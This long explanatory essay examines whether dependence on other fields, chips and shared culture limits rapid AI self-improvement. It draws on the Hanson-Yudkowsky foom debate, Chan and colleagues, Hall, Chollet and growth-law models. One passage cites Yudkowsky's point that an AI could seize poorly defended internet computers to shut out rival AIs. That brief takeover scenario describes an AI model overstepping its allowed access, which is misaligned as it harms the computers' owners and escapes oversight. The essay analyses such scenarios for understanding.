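# Does the interdependence of fields of knowledge prevent rapid AI self-improvement?

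## What does the objection say, and what is it aimed at?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work better. When this keeps progress accelerating instead of levelling off, people call it an intelligence explosion. One objection to the idea is that fields of science and technology seldom advance alone. A better computer chip, for example, requires better optics, purer materials, a factory, a power supply and people who know how to run them. On this view, a machine that improved only itself would soon be held back by the fields it had not improved.

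### From Good's machine to the automated laboratory

The objection is aimed at an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out a step that Good left implicit, which is that the better machine designs a better one still, and so on.

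The word "unquestionably" is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of economic models to show that machines could design their successors without causing an intelligence explosion. The difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than the machines' ability to find them, or the process might run short of some input that the machines do not supply.

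Good also defined his machine as better than people at every intellectual task, which includes chemistry and chip design as well as programming. Present-day versions of the argument start from much less. Twenty-two researchers, some of them at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, published the fullest of these in September 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) begins with systems that are good at one kind of work, AI research. As the systems improve, they amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which builds better systems that enlarge the workforce again. The paper concentrates on a software intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms and training methods alone, on a fixed stock of chips. It does so because a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas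 better chips usually have to wait years for manufacturing and construction.

The AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's systems do. It also doesn't estimate how much 20 million researchers could get done with one company's chips.

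Chan and colleagues know this, and they list four frictions that push against the loop:

- **Diminishing returns to research.** Each further advance takes more research effort than the last, as in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. Extra researchers also duplicate one another's work.
- **Compute and data.** Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips, and models need something to train on.
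- **Hard-to-automate tasks.** If AI can do most of the work but not all of it, the remainder may set the pace.
- **Time-intensive processes.** Training a leading model can take three months or more.

Chan and colleagues conclude that the loop could overcome all four frictions, but their evidence is thinnest on hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes, the two that most resemble the interdependence objection. On compute, they report that a software explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, and that the available data do not settle whether they must. On hard-to-automate tasks, they rely on *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In its model of many linked fields, automation overcomes such obstacles if it advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they lack data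 on which tasks will stay hard to automate and have no direct evidence on how much slow processes would delay progress.

### The objection in four steps

Set out as an argument, the objection runs:

1. Advances in a field draw on other fields, on tools and on institutions.
2. A self-improving system improves only some of these.
3. More of what it improves cannot make up for the rest.
4. So the loop slows to the pace of the rest.

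How much step 4 limits self-improvement depends on how fast the rest moves. If chip factories and laboratories are speeding up, perhaps because AI is helping to run them, a loop that moves at their pace could still move quickly.

The objection can be aimed at the claim that AI itself will improve explosively or at the claim that the rest of technology will follow, and people on both sides switch between the two. Chan and colleagues defend the possibility of explosive AI progress but concede that even AI systems that are superhuman in every area might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow capabilities, such as finding improvements to algorithms, and the broad ones on which most economic effects depend. The objection could therefore be wrong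 about AI research, which happens mostly on computers, but right about medicine or manufacturing.

If all its premises are true, the objection might support a strong conclusion or only a weak one. The strong conclusion is that no intelligence explosion is possible. The weak one is that an explosion could happen, but more slowly than Good's picture suggests and spread across society instead of concentrated in one system.

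The strong version of the objection requires more than a ceiling on AI progress, because people who expect an explosion also accept a ceiling. Chan and colleagues, for example, grant that computational and physical limits must eventually end the acceleration. To rule out an explosion, the missing inputs must hold AI back before it has moved far beyond people. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) collects the sceptics' strongest points: models that train on their own output without any outside signal get worse, computational and physical limits may prevent runaway growth even with such a signal, and current systems lack "research taste", the ability to pick problems worth working on. But the survey adds that none of these results limits what AI could achieve through bounded self-improvement directed by people.

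The weak version of the objection claims only that dependence on other fields will dampen the self-improvement loop, which may still be fast. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), on the possible path from human-level AI to superintelligence, argues that manufacturing better chips will dampen the loop because it involves handling physical things, which nobody can speed up arbitrarily. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, focus more on where the growth happens. They hold that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, created larger groups that could think together without changing the individual brain. They expect the next leap, which they think has already begun, to come from billions of people working with still more AI agents, "intelligence growing like a city". Whether growth is spread across society is a separate question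 from whether it is slow.

The main reply to the objection is that improvement can be domain-general, meaning that a gain in ability carries over to many fields, including ones in which nobody was trying to improve the system. This reply does not dispute premise 1. Against premise 2, the argument is that a system that gets better at AI research by getting better at reasoning also becomes a better chip designer and roboticist, so little remains unimproved. Good's machine has this breadth by definition. A system trained to excel at AI research may not have it, and Cunningham and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI improves at research benchmarks while its broader abilities lag.

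Against premise 3, the reply is that better thinking gets more out of whatever is scarce. Chan and colleagues mention several ways this might happen in AI research. Researchers might learn to predict the result of a large training run from small ones, run each experiment with fewer resources, or find improvements that need no experiment at all. The system then only has to need less of the scarce input, not improve the input itself. How much less it would need is an empirical question that can't be settled by defining intelligence.

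### Diminishing returns

Economists have a compact way of asking whether a self-improving field speeds up or runs down. Write S for the quality of AI software. In a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the speed of progress depends on the number of researchers and on how much they have already found. An exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra progress extra researchers bring. Another, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Now let AI do all the research. Better software runs more AI researchers on the same chips, so the workforce grows in proportion to S, and with suitable units the whole model shrinks to one line:

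dS/dt = S^(1−b), where b = β − λ

The left side is the speed at which S rises. The number b measures the drag that remains after accounting for the growing workforce. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, S^(−b), which rises as S rises if b is negative, stays constant if b is zero, and falls if b is positive.

- **b below 0:** the growth rate rises as S rises, each doubling takes less time than the last, and S reaches infinity in finite time. With b = −0.5, a fourfold rise in S doubles the growth rate.
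- **b equal to 0:** the growth rate stays constant, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- **b above 0:** S keeps rising but ever more slowly in percentage terms. With b = 0.5, a fourfold rise in S halves the growth rate. With b = 1, S follows a straight line.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity as a literal forecast. The curve may fit well while AI improves enormously, until some limit that the equation leaves out takes over. He also shows that the infinity depends on how long each round of the loop takes. If building the next system always takes at least some minimum time, S stays finite at every date, however large the gain in each round, though it can still grow faster than any exponential. Slow training runs would therefore rule out the mathematical singularity but not an explosion.

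Researchers estimate the drag by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which in the model means an explosion. Chan and colleagues express the result as r, the ratio of λ to β, which is above 1 when b is below 0. They cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so b = −0.39. At that value, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster within about a year and a half.

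Those figures deserve some suspicion. For two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval reaches below 1, where progress fades. A λ of 1.40 is also odd. It means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the progress, while Ord gives λ as at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping the same ratio still produces an explosion, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about two years. Interdependence also affects the data. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the authors who publish in an area, and if the area is defined narrowly, the count leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work helped to drive the progress.

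### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is an input that limits the whole result because more of the other inputs cannot make up for a shortage of it. In the standard illustration, someone with a hundred left shoes and ten right shoes has ten pairs, and another thousand left shoes would not add a pair. If the number of right shoes grows by 5 per cent a year, so does the number of pairs, however fast the number of left shoes increases. The step from premise 3 to the conclusion uses the same reasoning. AI researchers are the left shoes, and the right shoes might be chips for experiments, clinical trials or factory time.

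Most inputs can replace each other more easily than a left shoe can replace a right one. Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 for the shoes and practically infinite for two brands of the same petrol. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, and adding more of the plentiful one only brings output closer to a ceiling. If it is above 1, enough of the plentiful input can make up for a shortage of the other. Premise 3 is, in effect, the claim that the elasticity is below 1 for the things AI does not improve.

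Diminishing returns and bottlenecks both slow research, but they are different objections. Under diminishing returns, adding researchers always produces more progress, but each advance takes more of them, so the pace depends on how fast the workforce grows. With a bottleneck, adding researchers eventually produces almost no progress. A field could have every input it needs and still fizzle because its returns diminish too steeply (b above 0), or it could start with b well below 0 and stall because it runs short of an essential input.

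In the growth law, a bottleneck appears as a change in b. As researchers come to outnumber the experiments they can run, λ falls towards 0. If β stays at 1.01, b then rises from −0.39 to about 1, and growth changes from explosive to nearly linear. Cunningham and colleagues make the general point that the strength of the feedback loop at one moment need not last, so a real burst of acceleration can still end when some input runs short.

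This also limits what we can conclude from the historical estimates. A shop that has always bought left and right shoes in equal numbers has no record of what happens when the number of left shoes grows a thousandfold. AI research has a similar gap in its record, because its computing power grew rapidly while researchers were improving its software. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on that growth, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

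## Could one system outpace the economy it learns from?

Besides chips, AI researchers depend on other people for electricity, programming tools, mathematics and money, and the same people supply everybody else. If AI research accelerated sharply, one project might get far ahead of the rest of the world, or its suppliers, customers and rivals might speed up with it. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated which was more likely in a series of blog posts in 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.

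Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that growth could speed up a great deal. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson wrote that a few very rare innovations, such as those that led to farming and industry, had suddenly changed the growth rate of the whole economy, and that another could lie ahead. The two disagreed about whether a speed-up could be local, meaning confined to one project.

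### Many small gains, widely shared

Hanson made this case before the debate, in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), where he argued that people who think about the future imagine too much self-sufficiency, whether in space colonies, all-purpose factories the size of a refrigerator, or thinking machines. The modern world is rich because people specialise and trade. Chips keep getting harder to shrink, for example, but the industry can keep shrinking them because a richer world spends more on the problem. When regions were isolated, the smaller ones grew more slowly. An isolated project therefore gives up much of what makes fast growth possible.

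Hanson wrote that a small group could race ahead and take over only under two conditions. Progress in its technology must depend only on advances in that same technology, which the group can keep producing at will, and that progress alone must be enough to dominate everything else. "The world has not yet seen a technology fitting this description," he added.

Hanson's November 2008 post "Fund UberTool?" presents this idea as a business plan for an imaginary company whose tools are good for improving one another. UberTool plans to keep its best improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson agreed that tools sometimes improve one another in rapid bursts, but said the bursts usually run out quickly. He counted at most three in human history that had a large and lasting effect on world growth,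 and asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

"Engelbart as UberTool?", posted the next day, gives a real example. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 he was showing a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But according to Hanson's "Friendly Teams", the tools didn't make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that traveling through time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools need a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights" that build up across a large community of makers and users.

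One team that lost its funding is weak evidence about every possible team, and Engelbart's tools never did research themselves. But Hanson's challenge still stands. Anyone who finds UberTool absurd and a self-improving AI plausible has to explain how they differ.

Hanson's fourth post, "Friendliness Factors", lists conditions that affect how far the best competitor in a field outperforms the others. Three matter most here. The margin grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. It shrinks when firms need inputs from each other, because a winner's suppliers then share its gains. It also shrinks when information leaks, because others copy the leader. He thought that farming and industry had spread their benefits more widely than earlier breakthroughs mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

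### Rewriting the process that improves things

Yudkowsky's answer to UberTool starts from his June 2008 post "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", which distinguishes the things that get improved from the process that improves them. Natural selection produced cats and dinosaurs while changing very little itself. People have produced one science after another with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. Occasionally a change improves the process itself, and later improvements come faster. Sex did this in evolution, and writing and science did it, more shallowly, in human thought.

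Such changes have been few, and Yudkowsky thinks the ones in evolution were simple. He says a good programmer would come up with similar ideas in the first ten minutes of thinking about the design. So a handful of insights about the system that produces insights might matter more than thousands of small ones about tools. A program that understood its own design could rewrite all of it, including the parts that do the rewriting. Past growth rates came from brains that stayed the same, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to extend them to a machine whose "brain" would change.

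In a comment under "Friendliness Factors" he applied this to Engelbart. He accepted all of Hanson's factors and added some of his own, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought recursivity and the way early wins help a competitor win again explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Engelbart's inventions gave his team new tools, but the team still thought with the same brains. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he didn't see why AIs would build on early wins any better than human teams of toolmakers do.

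Yudkowsky also noted that more than one actor can use a good design unless patents prevent it, whereas an AI that seized poorly defended computers on the internet could shut other AIs out of them. A lone project can therefore read what others have published instead of trading for it, but it can't get more computers that way.

Hanson had already answered the June post in "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism" by testing it against history. If changes to the process of improvement matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with them. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells to the first animals, and found that perhaps two fitted Yudkowsky's scheme. The jumps in growth that came with humans, farming and industry were of similar size, though Yudkowsky's theory seemed to predict that the first would be far larger than the others. Hanson also did not believe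 that writing caused farming, since few people could write and their writing did little to help farmers. He guessed that industry came from networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

These tests are rough. The fossil record is poor, as Hanson admits, and Yudkowsky objected that growth should be measured against the ability of whatever produces it, not against time. Hanson's stronger point is that a system may be able to change every part of itself without knowing which changes would help. Yudkowsky says much the same about a weak AI, which he compares to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. They agree that there is a threshold, but neither says how a project would know it had crossed it.

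Yudkowsky's case would also fail if returns diminished too steeply. In 2008 he argued that selection pressure on our ancestors had been roughly constant, and that each step towards the human brain had not taken exponentially longer than the one before. That is some evidence that better brain designs were not getting rapidly harder to reach. It is weaker evidence that a mind could find the next step in its own design, because selection worked by trying variants and needed no understanding. In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a 2013 technical report that closes the collection, Yudkowsky reframed the issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much extra thinking ability a system gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He treated the size of those returns as an open question and asked both sides to write down the curves they believed in, so that some could be ruled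 out using historical evidence.

### A project with 1 per cent of the research

To illustrate the argument about sharing, suppose the world's relevant research adds 100 units of usable knowledge a year, and one project contributes 1. If that project becomes ten times as productive, it produces 10 units a year while everyone else produces 99.

If a system that has become ten times better at research must make its own advances in every field, its knowledge grows by 10 units a year. The others share their results, so their knowledge grows by 99 units a year, and the system falls behind by 89. It adds a tenth of a unit a year in each of a hundred fields, while the others together add about one.

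If the project can read everyone else's work and keep its own secret, its knowledge grows by 109 units a year, while everyone else's grows by 99. The project then pulls ahead slowly, and its lead grows each year by about as much as the rest of the world learns in five weeks.

| Situation | Units the project gains in a year | Units everyone else gains in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Makes every advance itself | 10 | 99 |
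| Reads others' results, keeps its own secret | 109 | 99 |
| Reads others' results, and its own results leak | 109 | 109 |
| Everyone copies the method that made it ten times as productive | 1,000 | 1,000 |

To keep up with the others, the project needs 89 of their 99 units in a form it can use, or about 90 per cent. If a fifth of what they learn stays in trade secrets, or in the practical skill of people who run machines, the project falls behind despite its tenfold advantage. This calculation assumes that the others share everything among themselves. In practice they don't, so the project could keep up with less. Everyone else can read the published work too, so reading it can stop the project from falling behind, but only its own 10 secret units can put it ahead.

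These cases include no self-improvement after the first jump. If the project's productivity instead keeps doubling every year while everyone else's stays the same, after about 3.3 years it produces more than the rest of the world combined, whether or not it can read their work. Being able to read their work keeps it from falling behind in the meantime; otherwise it needs a little over five years to catch up.

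Copying limits a project's lead. If rivals learn its methods six months late, a project that doubles its productivity every year stays about 1.4 times as productive per researcher as its rivals. With 1 per cent of the world's researchers, it remains a minor contributor. A project of the same size that doubles its productivity every month stays 64 times as productive per researcher and does about two-fifths of the world's research. Hanson's picture holds if copying is fast compared with improvement, and Yudkowsky's holds if it is slow. They could have agreed about everything else and still expected different futures because they assumed different delays.

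### Whether a lone system should build or buy

The calculation counts only knowledge, but a project also needs things such as finished chips, which somebody has to make. J. Storrs Hall, an early writer on nanotechnology, worked out what this means for a lone AI, though not in his paper *Self-improving AI* (2007). In that paper, Hall asks whether a learning system could improve itself without limit. Every program that people had built to do so had stopped improving, and many researchers had concluded that the idea was a fallacy.

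Hall thinks self-improvement can build on itself without limit because the scientific community's already does. Individual scientists get set in their ways, but a community contains people with many different habits of thought, and eventually some of them hit on the one that suits the problem. He concludes that AIs could do the same only once there was a community of them at the level of research scientists, so a takeoff would be slower than people feared.

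Hall's argument gives Hanson less support than it may seem to, because Hall doesn't compare the gains from self-improvement with the gains from trade in this paper or require the community to be spread across the economy. He says that anyone able to build a machine with human-level intelligence could build one that emulates the scientific community, and a single company could own it. It is less clear whether a company could fill such a community with copies of one program. Hall's community succeeds because its members have different blind spots, and copies may share the same ones.

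He made the argument about trade a year later at AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence, and restated it in 2009 in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*. There he estimates that 30,000 people work on improving AI and assumes that together they improve it about as fast as chips improve. One AI with the ability of one person would add about a thirty-thousandth to that rate by working on itself. He says it would do much better by working as an accountant and spending its salary on new hardware every year.

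Hall argues that an AI should stop trading only when it can match the whole market's progress on its own, and that it will never reach that point because AI will also be speeding up the market. In his view, an AI that learns to build better chips should still buy them from Intel, since Intel is learning too.

Hall's argument works well against a single machine with human ability, but it is much weaker against a large project. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, which is more than 600 times Hall's figure for the whole field. Against a project of that size, his conclusion depends on everyone else having equally good AI at about the same time. Hall assumes they will, because he expects human-level AI to be on sale at a falling price. But a project that hoped to outpace the rest of the economy would have a strong reason not to sell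 its AI.

His upper limit also allows for very fast growth. He imagines all 30,000 researchers resigning in favour of AI copies and using their salaries to rent computers. Allowing for better hardware and software, he gets the equivalent of about 5 billion people after ten years. He doubts that growth would be so fast, because he expects diminishing returns and bottlenecks. Even so, the argument against a lone machine taking off overnight doesn't rule out a whole industry taking off within a decade. People might also stop being part of the trade. According to prhodes, in *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, a summary of Hall's conference talk, AIs would at first buy from people what they couldn't make themselves, and later trade only with each other.

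### What an explosion would still need from outside

In 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg asked what would most limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself, and suggested seven factors: economic growth, investment, experiments, software complexity, hardware supply, bandwidth and the speed of light. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) replied that none of these was likely to prevent an explosion. They assumed an AI already good enough to work in an AI laboratory, and asked whether it could lead to systems with 100 to 1,000 times human ability. They would call this an explosion even if it took a century, which makes their claim easier to defend and leaves Hanson little to disagree with.

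An AI project depends on the outside world most obviously for economic growth and investment. Loosemore and Goertzel expected any convincing demonstration to attract money, because governments would race one another and the AI would quickly make money in software and finance. They may well be right, but the project would still need the rest of the economy. Investors and customers want something in return, and a project that sells its AI to them gives its rivals a chance to buy and study it.

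They acknowledged that adding researchers can't speed up some experiments, but doubted that science had reached that limit. Laboratories complain about the shortage and cost of good scientists, not about slow experiments, and it would be an odd coincidence if science had run out of both talent and ways to speed up experiments at the same time. This is a fair reason to expect some gain from more researchers, but it can't show how large the gain would be.

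Their answer about hardware is the most cautious of the three. They thought that if the first capable AI needed a leading supercomputer, the world might build hundreds of such machines with a massive effort, but probably not a million within a couple of years. Much of an AI's advantage comes from copying an expert as often as one likes, so this would slow the early stages, when the pace would depend on chip factories that the AI project didn't own. Later, the AIs would help make hardware cheaper and the explosion would resume.

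Loosemore and Goertzel's answer on software increases that dependence. They wrote that if an AI found its own program too complex to improve, it could leave the software alone and develop faster hardware. But a project can work on software by itself, whereas for hardware it would have to rely on chipmakers or spend years learning to make chips. Loosemore and Goertzel were replying to the claim that an explosion is impossible, but their answer also supports Hanson's claim that an explosion wouldn't be local. They lean towards his side on that question themselves, since they thought it unlikely that a lone inventor could dramatically outpace teams working on similar projects, or that a team could keep such a project secret.

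### Free text and bought chips

Hanson's two conditions for a local takeoff are stricter than necessary, because a project doesn't have to make every advance itself if it can read or buy what others produce. To show that one project could outpace the economy, Yudkowsky's side needs evidence that a project's productivity compounds faster than its methods leak out, and that the project can either do without suppliers for a while or keep buying from them. Hanson's side needs evidence that progress depends on many small advances, so that no single secret is worth much, or that rivals quickly copy the large ones.

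Hanson granted in 2008 that, other things being equal, innovations in the process of improvement are probably stronger than ordinary ones. Yudkowsky granted that farming might have fed back into that process by multiplying the number of thinkers. He also thought that a modest invention, such as a series of drugs each worth five IQ points, would only shorten the economy's doubling time to about seven years. His more dramatic forecast applied only to a machine that could redesign itself completely.

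Neither concession affected the main disagreement. When Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, interviewed Hanson eight years later, he still thought a very rapid takeoff very unlikely. His main reason by then was that the human brain performs so many kinds of task that a few insights would not be enough to match it. Open Philanthropy thought it more plausible that a few insights could produce a system that learns quickly in many areas and gains the complexity it needs through that learning.

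Developers of today's language models use a fairly small set of training methods, as Yudkowsky would lead one to expect. They apply these methods to an enormous quantity of text containing the small insights of millions of people, whose importance Hanson would stress. In 1999, Hanson expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone made a single program with human-like breadth. That expectation has held up poorly, but he was right that such a program would get most of its knowledge from others.

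An AI company can now learn from published knowledge much as the project in the calculation learns from everyone else's work. Its rivals can train on the same public text, so any lead has to come from private methods and data, which employees can take with them when they leave.

Chips fit Hanson's account, and Hall's, much better. AI companies sell the use of their models and buy chips from specialists, which is close to what Hall advised his accountant to do. The chip makers share in the gains and also sell to each AI company's rivals. A company with a secret and much better training method would still have to bid against its rivals for hardware, unless better software let it make large advances with the chips it already had. Then it could pull ahead until the software gains ran out, when it would depend on its suppliers again.

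## Does human ability lie in the single mind or in shared culture?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether one project could outgrow the economy around it. François Chollet, a Google researcher who created the popular neural network library Keras, raised a more basic doubt in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that most human intelligence exists outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions, so a machine with a better brain would gain much less than people expect. Yudkowsky quoted the essay at length and answered it that December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

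### Chollet's argument

Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He argued that human intelligence is specialized for human life, as an octopus's is for the life of an octopus. He doubted that a newborn human's brain placed in an octopus's body would learn to use eight arms, or even survive more than a few days. If ability depends on how well a brain fits its body and surroundings, improving the brain alone won't raise ability far, just as speeding up a conveyor belt won't raise the output of a whole factory.

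Chollet also argued that brains are not what holds people back. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never seen writing. Most of today's cleverest people don't solve great scientific problems or take over the world. In a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that Einstein succeeded because he was a genius who met a big problem at the right time, and that he might otherwise have remained a patent clerk. In Chollet's view, only civilisation can handle the larger problems. Since no person could build a superhuman AI alone, he concluded that no AI could build a better one alone either.

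Civilisation already improves itself, because science produces better computers and instruments, which help scientists do more science. Chollet accepted that this is recursive self-improvement, but argued that whenever one part of the system improves, another becomes the bottleneck, so progress is roughly linear. As evidence he cited Michael Nielsen's work on how experts rate the importance of past discoveries. The resources going into science had grown exponentially, yet by these ratings important discoveries were arriving at about the same rate as a century ago.

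The philosopher Magnus Vinding makes a similar case about tools in *When Machines Improve Machines*. People have always used their best existing tools to build the next ones, and engineers already depend on software for calculations that no person could do. A machine that designs machines would therefore continue an old process. Vinding cites the software engineer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which designs its chips on computers that contain its earlier chips. Each improvement helps with the next, but Naam observed in 2010 that the company's growth had slowed as it got larger. Vinding thinks that even a million times as many agents working on software would soon run short of hardware and energy. To get more, they would have to advance the whole economy, which everyone else is already trying to do.

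But Intel's growth is a poor measure of this loop, because its sales depend on demand and can level off while its chips keep improving. Its engineers, like Engelbart's team, also got better tools but kept the same brains. Vinding questions whether engineers were ever the main bottleneck, as Chollet questions whether brains are, and we can't tell from the Intel example.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky mostly succeeded in showing that Chollet's reasons don't rule out an intelligence explosion. He didn't try to prove that one will happen, which would be harder.

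Chollet had supported his claim about general intelligence with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that almost all of those possible problems have no pattern to find, whereas the real world is full of patterns. He used coin tosses to show how one method can be more general than another. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias. Laplace's rule of succession can learn the bias of any coin, because it gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about two-thirds. A person can also notice that heads and tails are alternating, which Laplace's rule can't detect.

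This answers the argument from the theorem but leaves open how much experience a general learner needs to become good at something new. Yudkowsky pointed out that Chollet had shown only that it needs some experience, not that it needs a lot. Yudkowsky didn't show that a little would be enough, either.

He then argued that the failure of clever people to take over the world doesn't show that intelligence has little power. By the same reasoning, the failure of the smartest chimpanzees to build rockets would show that no human can walk on the Moon. Human brains all share one design and vary little in size, so the gap between Einstein and an average person is a poor guide to what a brain a hundred times larger, or 10,000 times faster, could do.

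That is a good answer to the argument from clever people but a weaker one to the argument from culture, because humans differ from chimpanzees in both brains and culture. People 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do, but they didn't build rockets. Vinding also counts hands, speech, upright walking and a brain that can acquire culture among the human advantages. One participant in a discussion he replied to suggested that humans had crossed a threshold of intelligence beyond which a species gets the full benefit of culture, and that self-improvement might have a similar threshold. Vinding doubted this. He sees progress as many separate advances that lead to one another, as when better materials lead to more energy, which leads to better materials.

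Chollet had also pointed to children who grow up without human company and never fully acquire language. Yudkowsky compared this to the visual part of the brain, which develops badly without light. Children nearly always grew up among people, so evolution didn't select for brains that could manage without them. He concluded that children's need for company doesn't rule out designing a mind that needs less of it. This is a fair point about what is possible, but a designer would still have to supply whatever the children were missing.

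Yudkowsky's best evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go. Human players built up their knowledge of the game over many generations, and even a very talented person couldn't reinvent enough of it alone to beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero became far better than any human after playing against itself for three days, so at least in Go, a machine doesn't need the knowledge humans have accumulated.

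But Go suits this method unusually well, because the program could play millions of games inside a computer and every game ended in a clear result. Yudkowsky argued that humanity also taught itself by a kind of self-play, since no other civilisation taught it. Still, people learned most of what they know by trying things in the physical world, which a program can't do as fast as it can play a board game. The example carries over best to mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer.

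He also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together in an online forum, led by four chess masters. The result suggests that people are bad at combining their thinking. But Kasparov had learned from earlier players too, so the result doesn't suggest that a mind can do without culture.

### Faster brains and slower progress

Chollet's boldest claim was that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but can't do new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that progress might be 50 times faster, which would be enough to prove Chollet wrong. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agreed with parts of the essay, also thought that simulating many average people at high speed would accelerate science.

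Even if Yudkowsky's guess is right, faster thinking could speed up research enormously without starting an explosion. His 50-fold gain from a thousandfold increase in thinking implies a λ of about 0.57 in the growth law. If β is 1.01, then b is about 0.44, so progress would jump and then gradually slow in percentage terms. This is only a rough check, because he offered the number as an illustration and the estimate of β was paired with a much higher λ.

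Chollet also said that self-improving systems make linear progress in practice, and Yudkowsky replied that any graph of world GDP refutes this. They were measuring different things. If scientists make one important discovery a year and each raises output by 2 per cent, the total number of discoveries grows linearly while output grows exponentially.

Neither pattern amounts to an explosion, although the world economy's growth rate has risen in rare jumps, which Hanson described. GDP also shows that an economy can keep getting round its bottlenecks for a long time. As Yudkowsky noted in the MIRI reply, the world did not run out of wheat in 1200. He broadly agreed with Chollet that recent science had not sped up, but he blamed human bureaucracies and expected, without offering evidence, that a single unified agent would avoid the problem.

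He had a better answer to the argument that self-improvement is nothing new. The chain reaction in a nuclear weapon is also a feedback loop, and it runs far faster than an economy. The loops that Chollet and Vinding describe are slow, but that doesn't show how fast a loop with fewer people in it could run.

### Lost skills and small islands

Anthropologists can test the importance of culture more directly by comparing people who have similar brains but share knowledge with different numbers of others. The best-known case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004) argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that the islanders then lost useful skills because they had too few people to learn from.

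When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Henrich thinks the Tasmanians probably also lost warm clothing, which people had made with bone tools. Fish bones disappear from the record too, although some archaeologists think they came from the stomachs of seals and that the Tasmanians never fished.

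Henrich's explanation is a model in which each learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. A larger group is more likely to include someone who does better. If N is the number of learners, L is the average loss in copying and s measures how much the results vary, then:

change in average skill per generation = s(0.577 + ln N) − L

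The gains and losses balance at about 83 learners for a skill with L five times s, and at about 1,670 for a harder skill with L eight times s. So if a flood reduced a group from 3,000 learners to 500, its members would keep improving at the easier skill and slowly lose the harder one, even though their brains had not changed.

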